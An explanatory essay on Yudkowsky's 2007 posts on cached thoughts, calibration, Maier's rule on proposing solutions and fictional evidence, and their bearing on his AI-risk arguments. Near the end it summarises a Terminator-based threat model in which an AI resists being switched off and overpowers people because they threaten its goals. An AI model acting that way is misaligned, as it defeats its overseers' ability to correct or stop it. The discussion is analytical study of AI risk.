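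He ends the post by warning that its own phrase, "cached thoughts", will come to mind the next time readers hear someone repeat an idea they think is silly, and he tells them to ask whether that thought is true. The warning is needed because the label is easiest to apply to other people's opinions, and it doesn't show whether an opinion is correct. One commenter defended "Death gives meaning to life" as a good and difficult thought with a long history in philosophy. Yudkowsky allows that the standard answer may sometimes be the best one, though he clearly doesn't think so in this case.

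### Originality without a recipe

In "The 'Outside the Box' Box", published the next day, Yudkowsky argues that people can't escape stock answers by looking for unusual ones, because they also have stock ideas of what is unusual. Nonconformists dress alike, and people may not recognise an artist as tortured unless the artist wears black. He also cites outsiders' enthusiasm for neural networks, which have since become widely successful. Venture capitalists tend to chase whichever revolutionary idea made someone rich six months ago, although they have a financial reason to avoid the crowd. The investor Steve Jurvetson told Yudkowsky that any two partners at Jurvetson's firm could approve a small investment, but that the firm would turn an idea down if all the partners liked it.

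Yudkowsky argues that originality depends on comparison with other people, whereas truth and good design do not. The belief that two and two make four is unoriginal but still true. Someone who sets out to build an original mousetrap mostly wants to seem original, and will copy whatever their friends regard as original. Trying to build the best possible mousetrap may lead to something new, because every improvement is a change. Aiming for quality instead of originality is sensible advice, but it doesn't tell people how to notice a stock idea while they are having it.

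"Original Seeing" comes closest to offering a method. It consists almost entirely of a passage from Robert Pirsig's *Zen and the Art of Motorcycle Maintenance* about a student who wanted to write a 500-word essay on the United States. Her teacher suggested narrowing the subject to the town of Bozeman, Montana, but she couldn't think of anything to say. He narrowed it to the main street, and she came back in tears. Finally he told her angrily to write about the front of the opera house, starting with the upper left-hand brick. She sat down at a hamburger stand across the street and started writing about the first brick, and by the third she couldn't stop and went on to hand in 5,000 words.

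Pirsig explains that the student had been trying to repeat things she had heard. She had heard nothing about Bozeman worth repeating, and it hadn't occurred to her that she could look for herself. Nobody has a stock opinion about one particular brick, so she had to look at it. In the book, the teacher later has a whole class write for an hour about the backs of their thumbs, and nobody complains of having nothing to say.

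Yudkowsky admits that he doesn't know whether the story happened. It shows how a person can start making their own observations, but not that those observations lead to better conclusions. The method can still help with a large question. Someone who has only slogans about schools, for example, could spend a morning in one classroom and write down what happens there. That classroom may be unusual, though, so this is a better way to get new ideas than to test them.

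The third of these posts, "How to Seem (and Be) Deep", is about a discussion of death that Yudkowsky attended in Silicon Valley. Most people there said that death gives life meaning or is a blessing in disguise. Yudkowsky was the only transhumanist present, meaning someone who wants technology to overcome human limits such as ageing. He said that if people were hit on the head with a baseball bat every week, they would soon invent reasons it was good for them, but that nobody who wasn't being hit would ask to be. Several people told him afterwards that he was deep.

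Because he had answered immediately, he concluded that he must have worked out most of what he said long before, rather than on the spot. Transhumanists have their own stock answer, that death is a pointless tragedy people make excuses for. His remarks sounded profound because his listeners had never heard this answer, the remarks fitted together, and each was only one step from something they already believed. He suspects that Eastern philosophy sounds profound to Westerners for similar reasons, and he recalls an economist who seemed brilliantly original on television by repeating material from a first-year course.

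This is the most useful of the posts on originality because Yudkowsky admits that his own rare opinion also came from a shared stock. He adds that listeners can't tell from how impressive an opinion sounds whether the speaker thought it through. This corrects an impression that readers could easily take from "Cached Thoughts", that only common opinions are borrowed. He advises people who want to be deep, as well as seem deep, to think about important subjects for themselves, without stopping at the first answer or keeping any that seem vaguely unsatisfactory.

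### Twenty-four job offers

Yudkowsky (2007), in *We Change Our Minds Less Often Than We Think*, argues that people leave the answer they first lean towards less often than they expect. He relies on a single result from Tversky and another psychologist, Dale Griffin, who discreetly asked 24 colleagues choosing between job offers how likely they were to take each one. On average the colleagues gave their likelier choice a 66% chance, but only one of the 24 took the other job.

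People are well calibrated if things they call 66% likely happen about 66% of the time. If the 24 people were well calibrated, about eight of them (34%) should have taken the job they thought less likely. Luck is a poor explanation for the difference, because if each person had a 34% chance of switching, one switch or none would occur in only about one in 1,600 such studies. The sample is small, though, so the true rate of switching could be anywhere from almost nothing to about one in five.

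Yudkowsky says that reading this on 1 August 2003 changed the way he thought. He concluded that once people can guess what their answer will be, they have probably already decided, and that they can usually guess within half a second of hearing the question. The half second doesn't come from the study, since Griffin and Tversky didn't time anything. People with two job offers may also have been thinking about them for weeks.

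The paper appeared in *Cognitive Psychology* in 1992, and an earlier version is included in *Decision Under Conflict* (Tversky, 1990), a report to the US Air Force office that funded the work. *Decision Under Conflict* presents the job-offer result as an informal observation before a proper experiment, and calls it "suggestive but not conclusive" because people may enjoy feeling undecided or may not want to seem too sure of themselves. The researchers then asked 60 students how they would answer an opinion poll later in the term, and gave them the poll a couple of months later. The students were again underconfident, but much less so. In another experiment, students predicted their own moves in a game where two players could either cooperate or exploit each other, and their confidence was about right.

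In a 1990 study by Vallone, Griffin and colleagues, students predicted what they would do later in the academic year, such as whether they would go to the beach. They were too confident in their predictions.

| What people predicted about themselves | People | Average confidence | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which job they would take | 24 | 66% | 96% |
| Their answers to a poll months later | 60 | 81% | 87% |
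| Their moves in a game | 25 | 84% | 81% |
| Everyday actions later in the year | 92 | 79% | 69% |

The textbook *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making* describes a larger group of experiments, with more than 10,000 judgments, in which people were overconfident by roughly 10 to 15% about their own behaviour and other people's. Yudkowsky's title is therefore wrong as a general rule, though it fits choices between familiar options when little is likely to change before the decision.

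Tversky and Griffin explain why such choices are different. Suppose the arguments for job A outweigh those for job B by two to one. People tend to report the balance of the arguments as their confidence, which gives about two thirds. That is too low, because a person who finds A slightly better will choose A almost every time unless something changes their view. In an unfamiliar situation, people form strong impressions from little evidence and become overconfident.

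This explanation also weakens the moral that Yudkowsky draws. The 23 people who took the job they leaned towards may have been right to do so, because staying with an answer is a mistake only if the answer is bad or new evidence should have changed it. The study has no information about either. It suggests that an early preference between familiar options usually becomes the decision, which is reason enough to be careful about how that preference forms.

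### Discussing the problem first

In *Hold Off On Proposing Solutions*, Yudkowsky recommends thinking about a problem before proposing any answer. He quotes a passage from the psychologist Robyn Dawes's *Rational Choice in an Uncertain World* (1988) about Norman Maier, who noticed that groups start proposing solutions as soon as they meet a problem. The members then argue about the merits of these proposals and become attached to their own, and better ones never come up. Maier's edict was to propose nothing until the group had discussed the problem as thoroughly as possible.

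Maier tested it with a role play. Three workers of unequal ability rotate among three jobs of unequal difficulty. The ablest worker, who dominates the others, wants to rotate to avoid boredom. The least able worker knows they do the harder jobs less well but has gone along with rotating. An efficiency expert calculates that productivity would rise by 20% if the workers stopped rotating, with the ablest taking the hardest job and the least able the easiest. The three workers and a foreman then discuss the proposal.

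Groups without the edict immediately start arguing about productivity versus boredom and autonomy, as if their only choices were to accept or reject the expert's plan. Groups with the edict are much more likely to find a third option, in which the two more able workers take turns at the two harder jobs while the least able stays on the easiest. This raises productivity by 19%, almost as much as the expert's plan, and still gives the two more able workers some variety.

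Dawes gives no figures for how many groups found the compromise. The exercise also suits the edict unusually well, because people can find its good answer only by asking what each worker wants. Dawes used the edict with real groups and thought it helped, but admitted having no objective measure. One reader of Yudkowsky's post couldn't find the passage in Dawes's book, or any publication by Maier that matched the description. Another reader couldn't find the passage in the second edition either. Yudkowsky cites the first, so the editions probably differ.

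Maier's review article, "Assets and Liabilities in Group Problem Solving" (1967), has more direct evidence that early proposals crowd out later ones. Maier and Richard Hoffman had counted the favourable and unfavourable comments on each solution in small groups without a leader. The first solution to get 15 more favourable comments than unfavourable ones became the group's choice about 85% of the time, whatever its quality. Better solutions that came up afterwards had little chance of being chosen. This shows the problem that a rule against early proposals would have to prevent, but it doesn't prove that the rule would help.

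Yudkowsky extends Maier's edict from groups to individuals, advising them to try not to even think of an answer for a while. "Even half a minute would be an improvement over half a second", he writes. Maier's evidence doesn't cover this, since a person thinking alone has no public proposal to defend, but a 2008 study of chess players by Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet suggests that individuals have a similar problem. Expert players who had found a familiar way to win said they were looking for a quicker one, but their eyes kept returning to the squares that mattered for the first solution. The study doesn't show whether people can deliberately stop an answer from forming. One reader compared the attempt to meditation, which most people find difficult.

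Other readers worried that the edict would encourage endless analysis. A commenter answered that Maier's edict concerns only how to divide the time spent on a problem, not how much time to spend. A committee with an hour can spend the first twenty minutes discussing the problem and still finish on time. The edict could still cause delay if nobody sets a time limit, because "as thoroughly as possible" has no obvious end.

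A discussion with no solutions in it is also hard to picture, and one reader asked for an example. A systems engineer described meetings with clients who arrive with a design already in mind. The engineer asks how they would know the problem had been solved, and rephrases the question until someone tries to answer it. One group found this so difficult that the engineer handed them a pen and asked whether it solved their problem. They said no, and explaining why not gave the engineer the first requirement. A programmer had learned the same lesson late in a project, after making paper mock-ups of a new program. The manager tried them out, starting from a pretend email, and the two discovered that nobody needed the program.

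Several readers preferred a milder rule, under which people can mention early ideas, write them down, and go back to the problem. One had just learned this on a course in TRIZ, a problem-solving method, where the trainers also suggested using the early ideas to examine the problem further. Another found it easier than a ban, because ideas come whether or not they are allowed. The milder rule also avoids a difficulty one reader had when trying Maier's ban in casual conversation, where people nearly always asked to propose just one solution and promised not to get attached to it.

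An idea can still do harm after someone writes it down, because everyone in the room has heard it and may keep returning to it, as the chess players did. But while nobody is discussing the idea, it can't gather the favourable comments that Maier and Hoffman counted. No study that Yudkowsky or his readers mention compares the two rules. For most groups, the written list is the better rule to try first because people are more likely to follow it.

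## What do the posts contribute to Yudkowsky's arguments about AI?

Only one of the October posts is entirely about AI. In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, Yudkowsky reports that more than half the time when he brought up advanced AI, people mentioned the *Terminator* films, *The Matrix* or Isaac Asimov's robots. He would answer that he tried not to generalise from fictional evidence. Nobody in these conversations thought the films were true, but he argues that a story can distort people's judgment of the future even when they don't believe it.

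### Why a story makes a poor forecast

In a parody of an adventure story, Yudkowsky has the hero board an alien spacecraft with a weapon that is a titanium sword with 30% probability, a crowbar with 20% and a black discus with 45%. No novelist can write like this, because a novelist has to decide what happens, whereas a forecaster has to be able to say "I don't know". A reader called Nic, who had once tried to write a story using the rules of a role-playing game, doubted that probabilities were what made fiction unrealistic. Yudkowsky replied that letting chance pick the events wouldn't help, because an analyst needs to be able to give the stock market a 60% chance of rising and a 40% chance of falling, rather than roll a die and then firmly announce a fall.

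A story also influences which questions people ask. Someone who starts from *The Matrix* pictures robot armies and a long war, and asks who will win. They are less likely to ask how many kinds of mind an AI could have, or how much depends on how people first build it. Journalists used to ask Yudkowsky whether the future would be like *2001* or like *A.I.*, and he compares this to asking whether the government should cut benefits for disabled veterans or raise taxes on the rich.

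He also thinks people remember films as if they were historical cases. People who hear "Suppose we build a very smart AI" object that this led to nuclear war in *The Terminator*, in the tone they might use about a real war on another planet, though nobody hid in a shelter on 29 August 1997, the date of the war in the films. Yudkowsky once did something similar when someone cited a character from a Vernor Vinge novel as a sign that connecting brains to computers wouldn't make people much more intelligent. He indignantly replied that the character had lost most of his hardware, and then realised that he was arguing about the abilities of someone who didn't exist.

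Yudkowsky's point about memory, unlike his point about framing, needs laboratory support, and the support he gives is weak. He reasons that if a glimpse of a single word can shift people's estimates, a two-hour film must do far more damage. The studies of brief cues have not held up well since, so they can't support this conclusion. A commenter gave a more relevant example, citing radio reports that the television series *24* had influenced military interrogators and made civilians more accepting of torture.

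In *Why Science Fiction Informs How People Think About Science Facts*, Drezner agrees that people use films as remembered cases but is more forgiving about it. History has very few examples of a new technology threatening the whole world, so people use the examples they have, and experts do too. Ian Hogarth, for instance, refers to *Jurassic Park* in a long newspaper essay warning about AI, which Drezner discusses.

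### A hundred bits for *The Matrix*

Yudkowsky's most precise argument is about how much evidence a detailed scenario needs before it deserves attention. He says that anyone who opens by asking whether AIs will put people in capsules, as in *The Matrix*, has jumped to "a 100-bit proposition" without the 98 bits of evidence needed to make it worth considering. A bit of evidence is an observation that doubles the odds of a hypothesis. A 100-bit proposition is one of 2^100 equally likely possibilities, so its odds start at about 1 to 2^100. With 98 bits of evidence, the odds rise to about 1 to 4, and another eight bits raise them to about 64 to 1.

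| Evidence | Odds for the scenario | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 2^100 | About 1 in 10^30 |
| 98 bits | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| 106 bits | 64 to 1 | 98.5% |

A thinker has gathered 98 of the 106 bits by the time the scenario has a one-in-five chance. Most of the work therefore goes into finding the right possibility, and a person who takes a possibility from a film has skipped that work. Yudkowsky had made the same argument about Einstein in the September post "Einstein's Arrogance".

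The figure of 100 bits is an illustration, and the argument depends heavily on how much detail the scenario includes. Each independent detail with an even chance of being right adds one bit to the evidence needed. If someone drops 90 such details and keeps only a broad claim that needs ten bits, the odds start at about 1 to 1,000, and ten bits of evidence make the claim as likely as not. The argument is very strong against the capsules in *The Matrix*, but much weaker against the general idea that machines might one day overpower people.

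People underestimate how much added detail lowers the probability of a prediction. Yudkowsky (2006), in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks*, describes an experiment with professional forecasters. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance of both that break and a Russian invasion of Poland, and gave a higher figure, although two events together can't be more likely than either one alone.

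### Would a true forecast sound absurd?

*Stranger Than History*, posted six weeks before the essay on fiction, is about predictions that people reject because they sound silly. Yudkowsky invents absurd claims, including a shade of paint that makes people fall upwards and grandchildren who think it evil to jail thieves instead of spanking them. He then describes the modern world as someone in 1901 might have heard about it. There is an absolute speed limit, and lengths and times change for anyone who approaches it. Billions of adding machines form a worldwide network, much of which carries pornography. Grandchildren think it evil to say that someone shouldn't be president because she is black. He suggests that people in 1901 would have found the true claims no easier to believe than the invented ones.

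A commenter called Unnamed, who later corrected Yudkowsky on anchoring, pointed out that physicists had proposed the change in lengths in 1889 and again in 1892. The best physicists of 1901 would not have thought it crazy. Someone, evidently Yudkowsky, replied that specialists do often foresee such things, and concluded that people have to study a subject in technical depth to judge what is possible, because "surface absurdity counts for nothing".

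That is too strong, as a later reader explained. Most predictions that sounded silly in 1901 were silly, and Yudkowsky chose his examples knowing which ones had come true. Suppose five in every 1,000 silly-sounding predictions come true, compared with 300 in every 1,000 sensible-sounding ones. The future will then contain many things that once sounded silly, but any particular silly-sounding prediction will still probably be wrong. How a claim sounds is a reasonable guide for someone who knows nothing else about it, but it matters less as they learn more.

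Yudkowsky returned to the subject a week later. According to the summary in *[SEQ RERUN] Why is the Future So Absurd?*, he argued that the future seems absurd because hindsight makes past changes look like obvious steps towards a normal present, and because people struggle to imagine changes larger than those they already know about. This gives readers a reason not to dismiss advanced AI merely because it sounds like science fiction, but no reason to expect it.

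### Instant answers

Yudkowsky also uses AI as an example of a subject on which people settle on answers before thinking. In *Hold Off On Proposing Solutions*, he writes that a surprising number of people seem to know how to build a general AI but not how to build a program that recognises printed characters, which is much easier. He says most people also come up with a solution to Friendly AI, his term for an AI that has a good effect on the world, "within fifteen seconds", although the problem is very difficult. When an AI researcher asked who these people were, Yudkowsky said he meant random people in Silicon Valley or on internet chat channels. He said most researchers knew they couldn't build a general AI, but he suspected that some of them also came up with instant solutions to Friendly AI.

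One commenter objected to the comparison with character recognition, writing that it was "far from obvious" that no single elegant method could produce general AI and solve all the easier problems along the way. The commenter thought that researchers' repeated failures to find such a method had by then settled the question.

Developers have since trained large neural networks on enormous amounts of text and images, using much the same method for every subject. The resulting models can do many things, including read printed and handwritten pages, and nobody had to program character recognition into them separately. The commenter's first thought was therefore better than the concession, because an easier problem doesn't have to be solved first. Yudkowsky was still right about the people he had met, who had no working method of any kind, whereas the engineers who eventually built these models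 knew a great deal about recognising characters.

In *Cached Thoughts*, Yudkowsky describes decent people who hear about the risk of human extinction and say, "Well, maybe the human species doesn't deserve to survive." Because they would never shoot their own child, who belongs to the species, he concludes that they are repeating a stock phrase. In the published version of the global-risks chapter, he tells almost the same story but attributes the response to very large numbers of deaths, which "trigger a different mode of thinking". Both explanations are plausible, and the anecdote isn't enough to choose between them. Some of these people may also have been joking, or may have had their own reasons for a gloomy view of humanity.

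### From a chapter on extinction to the later posts

Much of the seemingly general advice in the October posts first appeared in that chapter as advice to people estimating the chance of human extinction, so the posts were closely tied to AI from the start. Yudkowsky wrote the chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a book co-edited by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, along with another on the dangers and benefits of AI. He sent drafts of both to several mailing lists in a single message, *Two draft papers*. The August 2006 draft already contains the wheel of fortune, the 24 colleagues choosing between job offers, Maier's edict and the phrase "generalization from fictional evidence". In it, Yudkowsky also complains that reporters writing about AI cite the *Terminator* films "as if they were documentaries".

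Later posts use this material to different degrees. "Artificial Addition" (November 2007) links to the essay on fiction, but its argument hardly depends on it. Yudkowsky imagines a world where people can add without knowing how they do it, and where engineers build calculators by typing in enormous tables of sums. Experts in this world suggest increasingly elaborate improvements, but they don't understand arithmetic, which is what they need. One misguided suggestion is a machine that learns sums by reading the web. Language models have since learned a good deal of arithmetic in roughly this way, without their designers first working out how the models would do it. The parable is fiction, so by the standard of the October essay it can illustrate Yudkowsky's view of AI research but isn't evidence for it.

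"Fake Utility Functions" (December 2007) relies on the earlier advice. It is about people who believe they have found one simple goal that would make a superintelligent machine safe. Yudkowsky quotes Maier and Dawes again and remarks that people solve Friendly AI extremely fast because it is an extremely tough problem. This explains why he met so many such proposals, but it doesn't show that any of them would fail. To show that, he needs a separate argument that human values are too complicated to reduce to a single principle.

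In "Contaminated by Optimism" (August 2008), Yudkowsky reuses the reasoning behind the 100-bit example. Some biologists once expected predators to limit their own breeding for the good of the group, as considerate people might. Yudkowsky argues that they had made most of their mistake once they singled out this idea because of human feeling, since they had almost no other reason to pick it from a huge number of possibilities. He thinks people make the same mistake when they expect an AI to do what a decent person would do. Of these three posts, "Contaminated by Optimism" draws most on the 2007 material, although the September post about Einstein would support its argument just as well.

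### Is *Terminator* a fair comparison?

Yudkowsky was still objecting to the films in 2018, when he told the writer Sam Harris in an interview that everyone on all sides was annoyed with journalists who put a picture of the Terminator on every article. He added that no sensible person in the debate expected computers to spontaneously develop a wish to harm people.

skluug, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that this gets the film wrong. Skynet, the military computer in *The Terminator*, doesn't hate anyone. It attacks because it regards people as a threat, and in the second film it fights back when its operators panic and try to switch it off. Researchers who worry about AI expect much the same thing, since a machine with almost any goal would have a reason to stop people interfering with it. The films leave out time for anything cleverer than a gunfight, but skluug thinks this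 makes the real danger "worse than Terminator" instead of unlike it. Telling people that the danger is nothing like the film, and then describing machines that exterminate humanity, will only confuse them.

Some readers replied that the films spend hours on battles against humanoid robots, which the humans can win, and only minutes on the reasons for the war. A viewer might conclude that robot soldiers are the danger. The author later called this the most glaring hole in the post, and withdrew a charge that it was "fundamentally dishonest" to reject the comparison. Others disagreed about how audiences react to the comparison. One had found that it made the risk feel more real to people, while another expected it to make engineers and policymakers take the risk less seriously. All of them relied on their own impressions, and one reader sensibly proposed testing the alternatives.

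skluug is right about the plot, but this doesn't answer the essay of 2007. A film can contain a sound argument, and its viewers still need some other reason to accept the premises. AISafety.info, a website that introduces newcomers to the subject, takes this position in an article on films and fables. It uses Skynet, King Midas and the Sorcerer's Apprentice to explain what might go wrong, and then tells readers to treat them "as illustrations rather than arguments".

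Wei Dai defended fiction on broader grounds in "Fictional Evidence vs. Fictional Insight", a LessWrong post of January 2010. Dai argued that a novel can supply an insight even if it supplies little evidence. Vinge's *A Fire Upon the Deep*, for example, had led Dai to see that a runaway growth in machine intelligence was possible, that it could end badly, and that people might be able to influence it. This fits the 100-bit argument, because if most of the effort goes into finding a possibility, a novel that brings a good one to a reader's attention is valuable. But novels also bring up many bad ones, and readers can't tell from the novels alone which are good.

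Yudkowsky seems to have agreed with part of this. When a reader asked whether he still recommended science fiction, he replied that people who never read any tend to imagine the present with jetpacks, and end up "spontaneously reinventing really bad science fiction". Another commenter compared film references to file compression, because "Have you seen *The Matrix*?" conveys in seconds an idea that might take an hour to explain, but with a lot of noise. A third had given a talk about civilisation-destroying machines and noticed that some listeners stopped taking the subject seriously, apparently because it reminded them of fiction.

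### Does the advice apply to Yudkowsky's own conclusions?

The advice favours no view about AI. A person who follows it should be equally suspicious of a stock reason for fear and a stock reason for calm. Yudkowsky's examples are less neutral. In the essay on fiction, he contrasts the robot armies of *The Matrix* with "a superintelligence snapping nanotechnological fingers", as if the films had distracted people from the more realistic possibility. His scenario is also specific, with a particular kind of machine and a particular technology, and it needs just as much evidence to single it out. He offers some elsewhere, but the October posts give no evidence that his scenario is more likely than the one he criticises.

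The cultural critic Dale Carrico made a similar objection to futurists within three months. Carrico (2008), in *From Future Shock to Future Fatigue*, wrote that their scenarios were often science fiction without the characters or plot, and suggested that some futurists resented novelists for writing better. The comparison to fiction is fair when a futurist describes only one future, though the insult is not evidence against any forecast. Carrico preferred the work of Jamais Cascio, who writes several scenarios at a time and treats none of them as a prediction. This is closer to what Yudkowsky had asked for, although writing several scenarios still doesn't establish how probable any of them is.

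Readers of the essay made the charge more personal. One observed that Yudkowsky's posts rarely contain probability distributions, and that he hadn't estimated how often people commit this fallacy or how much harm it does. Ten years later, another was amused that he had become famous for his Harry Potter fan fiction. Someone replied that the novels provide examples of clear thinking. That defense is reasonable as long as nobody treats the characters' successes as proof that the methods work.

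Readers also discussed whether Yudkowsky followed his own advice about solutions. In 2011 he wrote that he did philosophy by finding the answers he needed for a specific purpose, moving on, and going back later to make repairs. In a discussion of the ethics that a Friendly AI would need, a LessWrong commenter compared this with the passage on Maier and asked whether he had changed his mind. One reply was that "not immediately" is very different from "never", and that a thinker should have a detailed working guess within a year. Another reader supposed that Yudkowsky believed he had already examined the problem enough, and said that whether he was right depended on his standard for "enough". By the posts' advice, an answer given in fifteen seconds comes too early, but the posts give no standard for judging whether an answer reached after several years came late enough.

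Yudkowsky had already warned in the 2006 chapter that learning about biases makes people worse at thinking if they look for errors mainly in ideas they dislike. He adds that anyone who reads a paper on a global catastrophe is trusting its authors to have checked the comfortable and uncomfortable conclusions equally hard. This applies to his own papers too, and readers have to judge them by their arguments.

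### "Hold off" in alignment research

Later writing on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, has cited the advice on solutions. John Wentworth links to Yudkowsky's post in "MATS Models" (July 2022), which describes his exercises for new researchers in a training programme called SERI MATS. Later guides to choosing a research project and advice for people joining the programme also link to the post.

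However, alignment researchers often use exercises that start with proposing solutions, which Maier's rule forbids. In one called builder/breaker, one person proposes a way to make an AI safe, another looks for a situation in which the proposal would fail, and the first person tries to repair it. The "game tree of alignment" works in a similar way.

A commenter on Yudkowsky's post thought these exercises and the edict both worked by keeping people from growing attached to an early idea and teaching them more about the problem. The commenter added that the game's success depends on the players knowing that alignment is hard and expecting their first several ideas to be terrible. Someone who believed they had solved Friendly AI in fifteen seconds would probably get little out of the game, unless the person playing the breaker was very good.

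In July 2026, the LessWrong post "(Re)Reading the Sequences 1: Seeing with Fresh Eyes" began a new reading of the Sequences with these essays.
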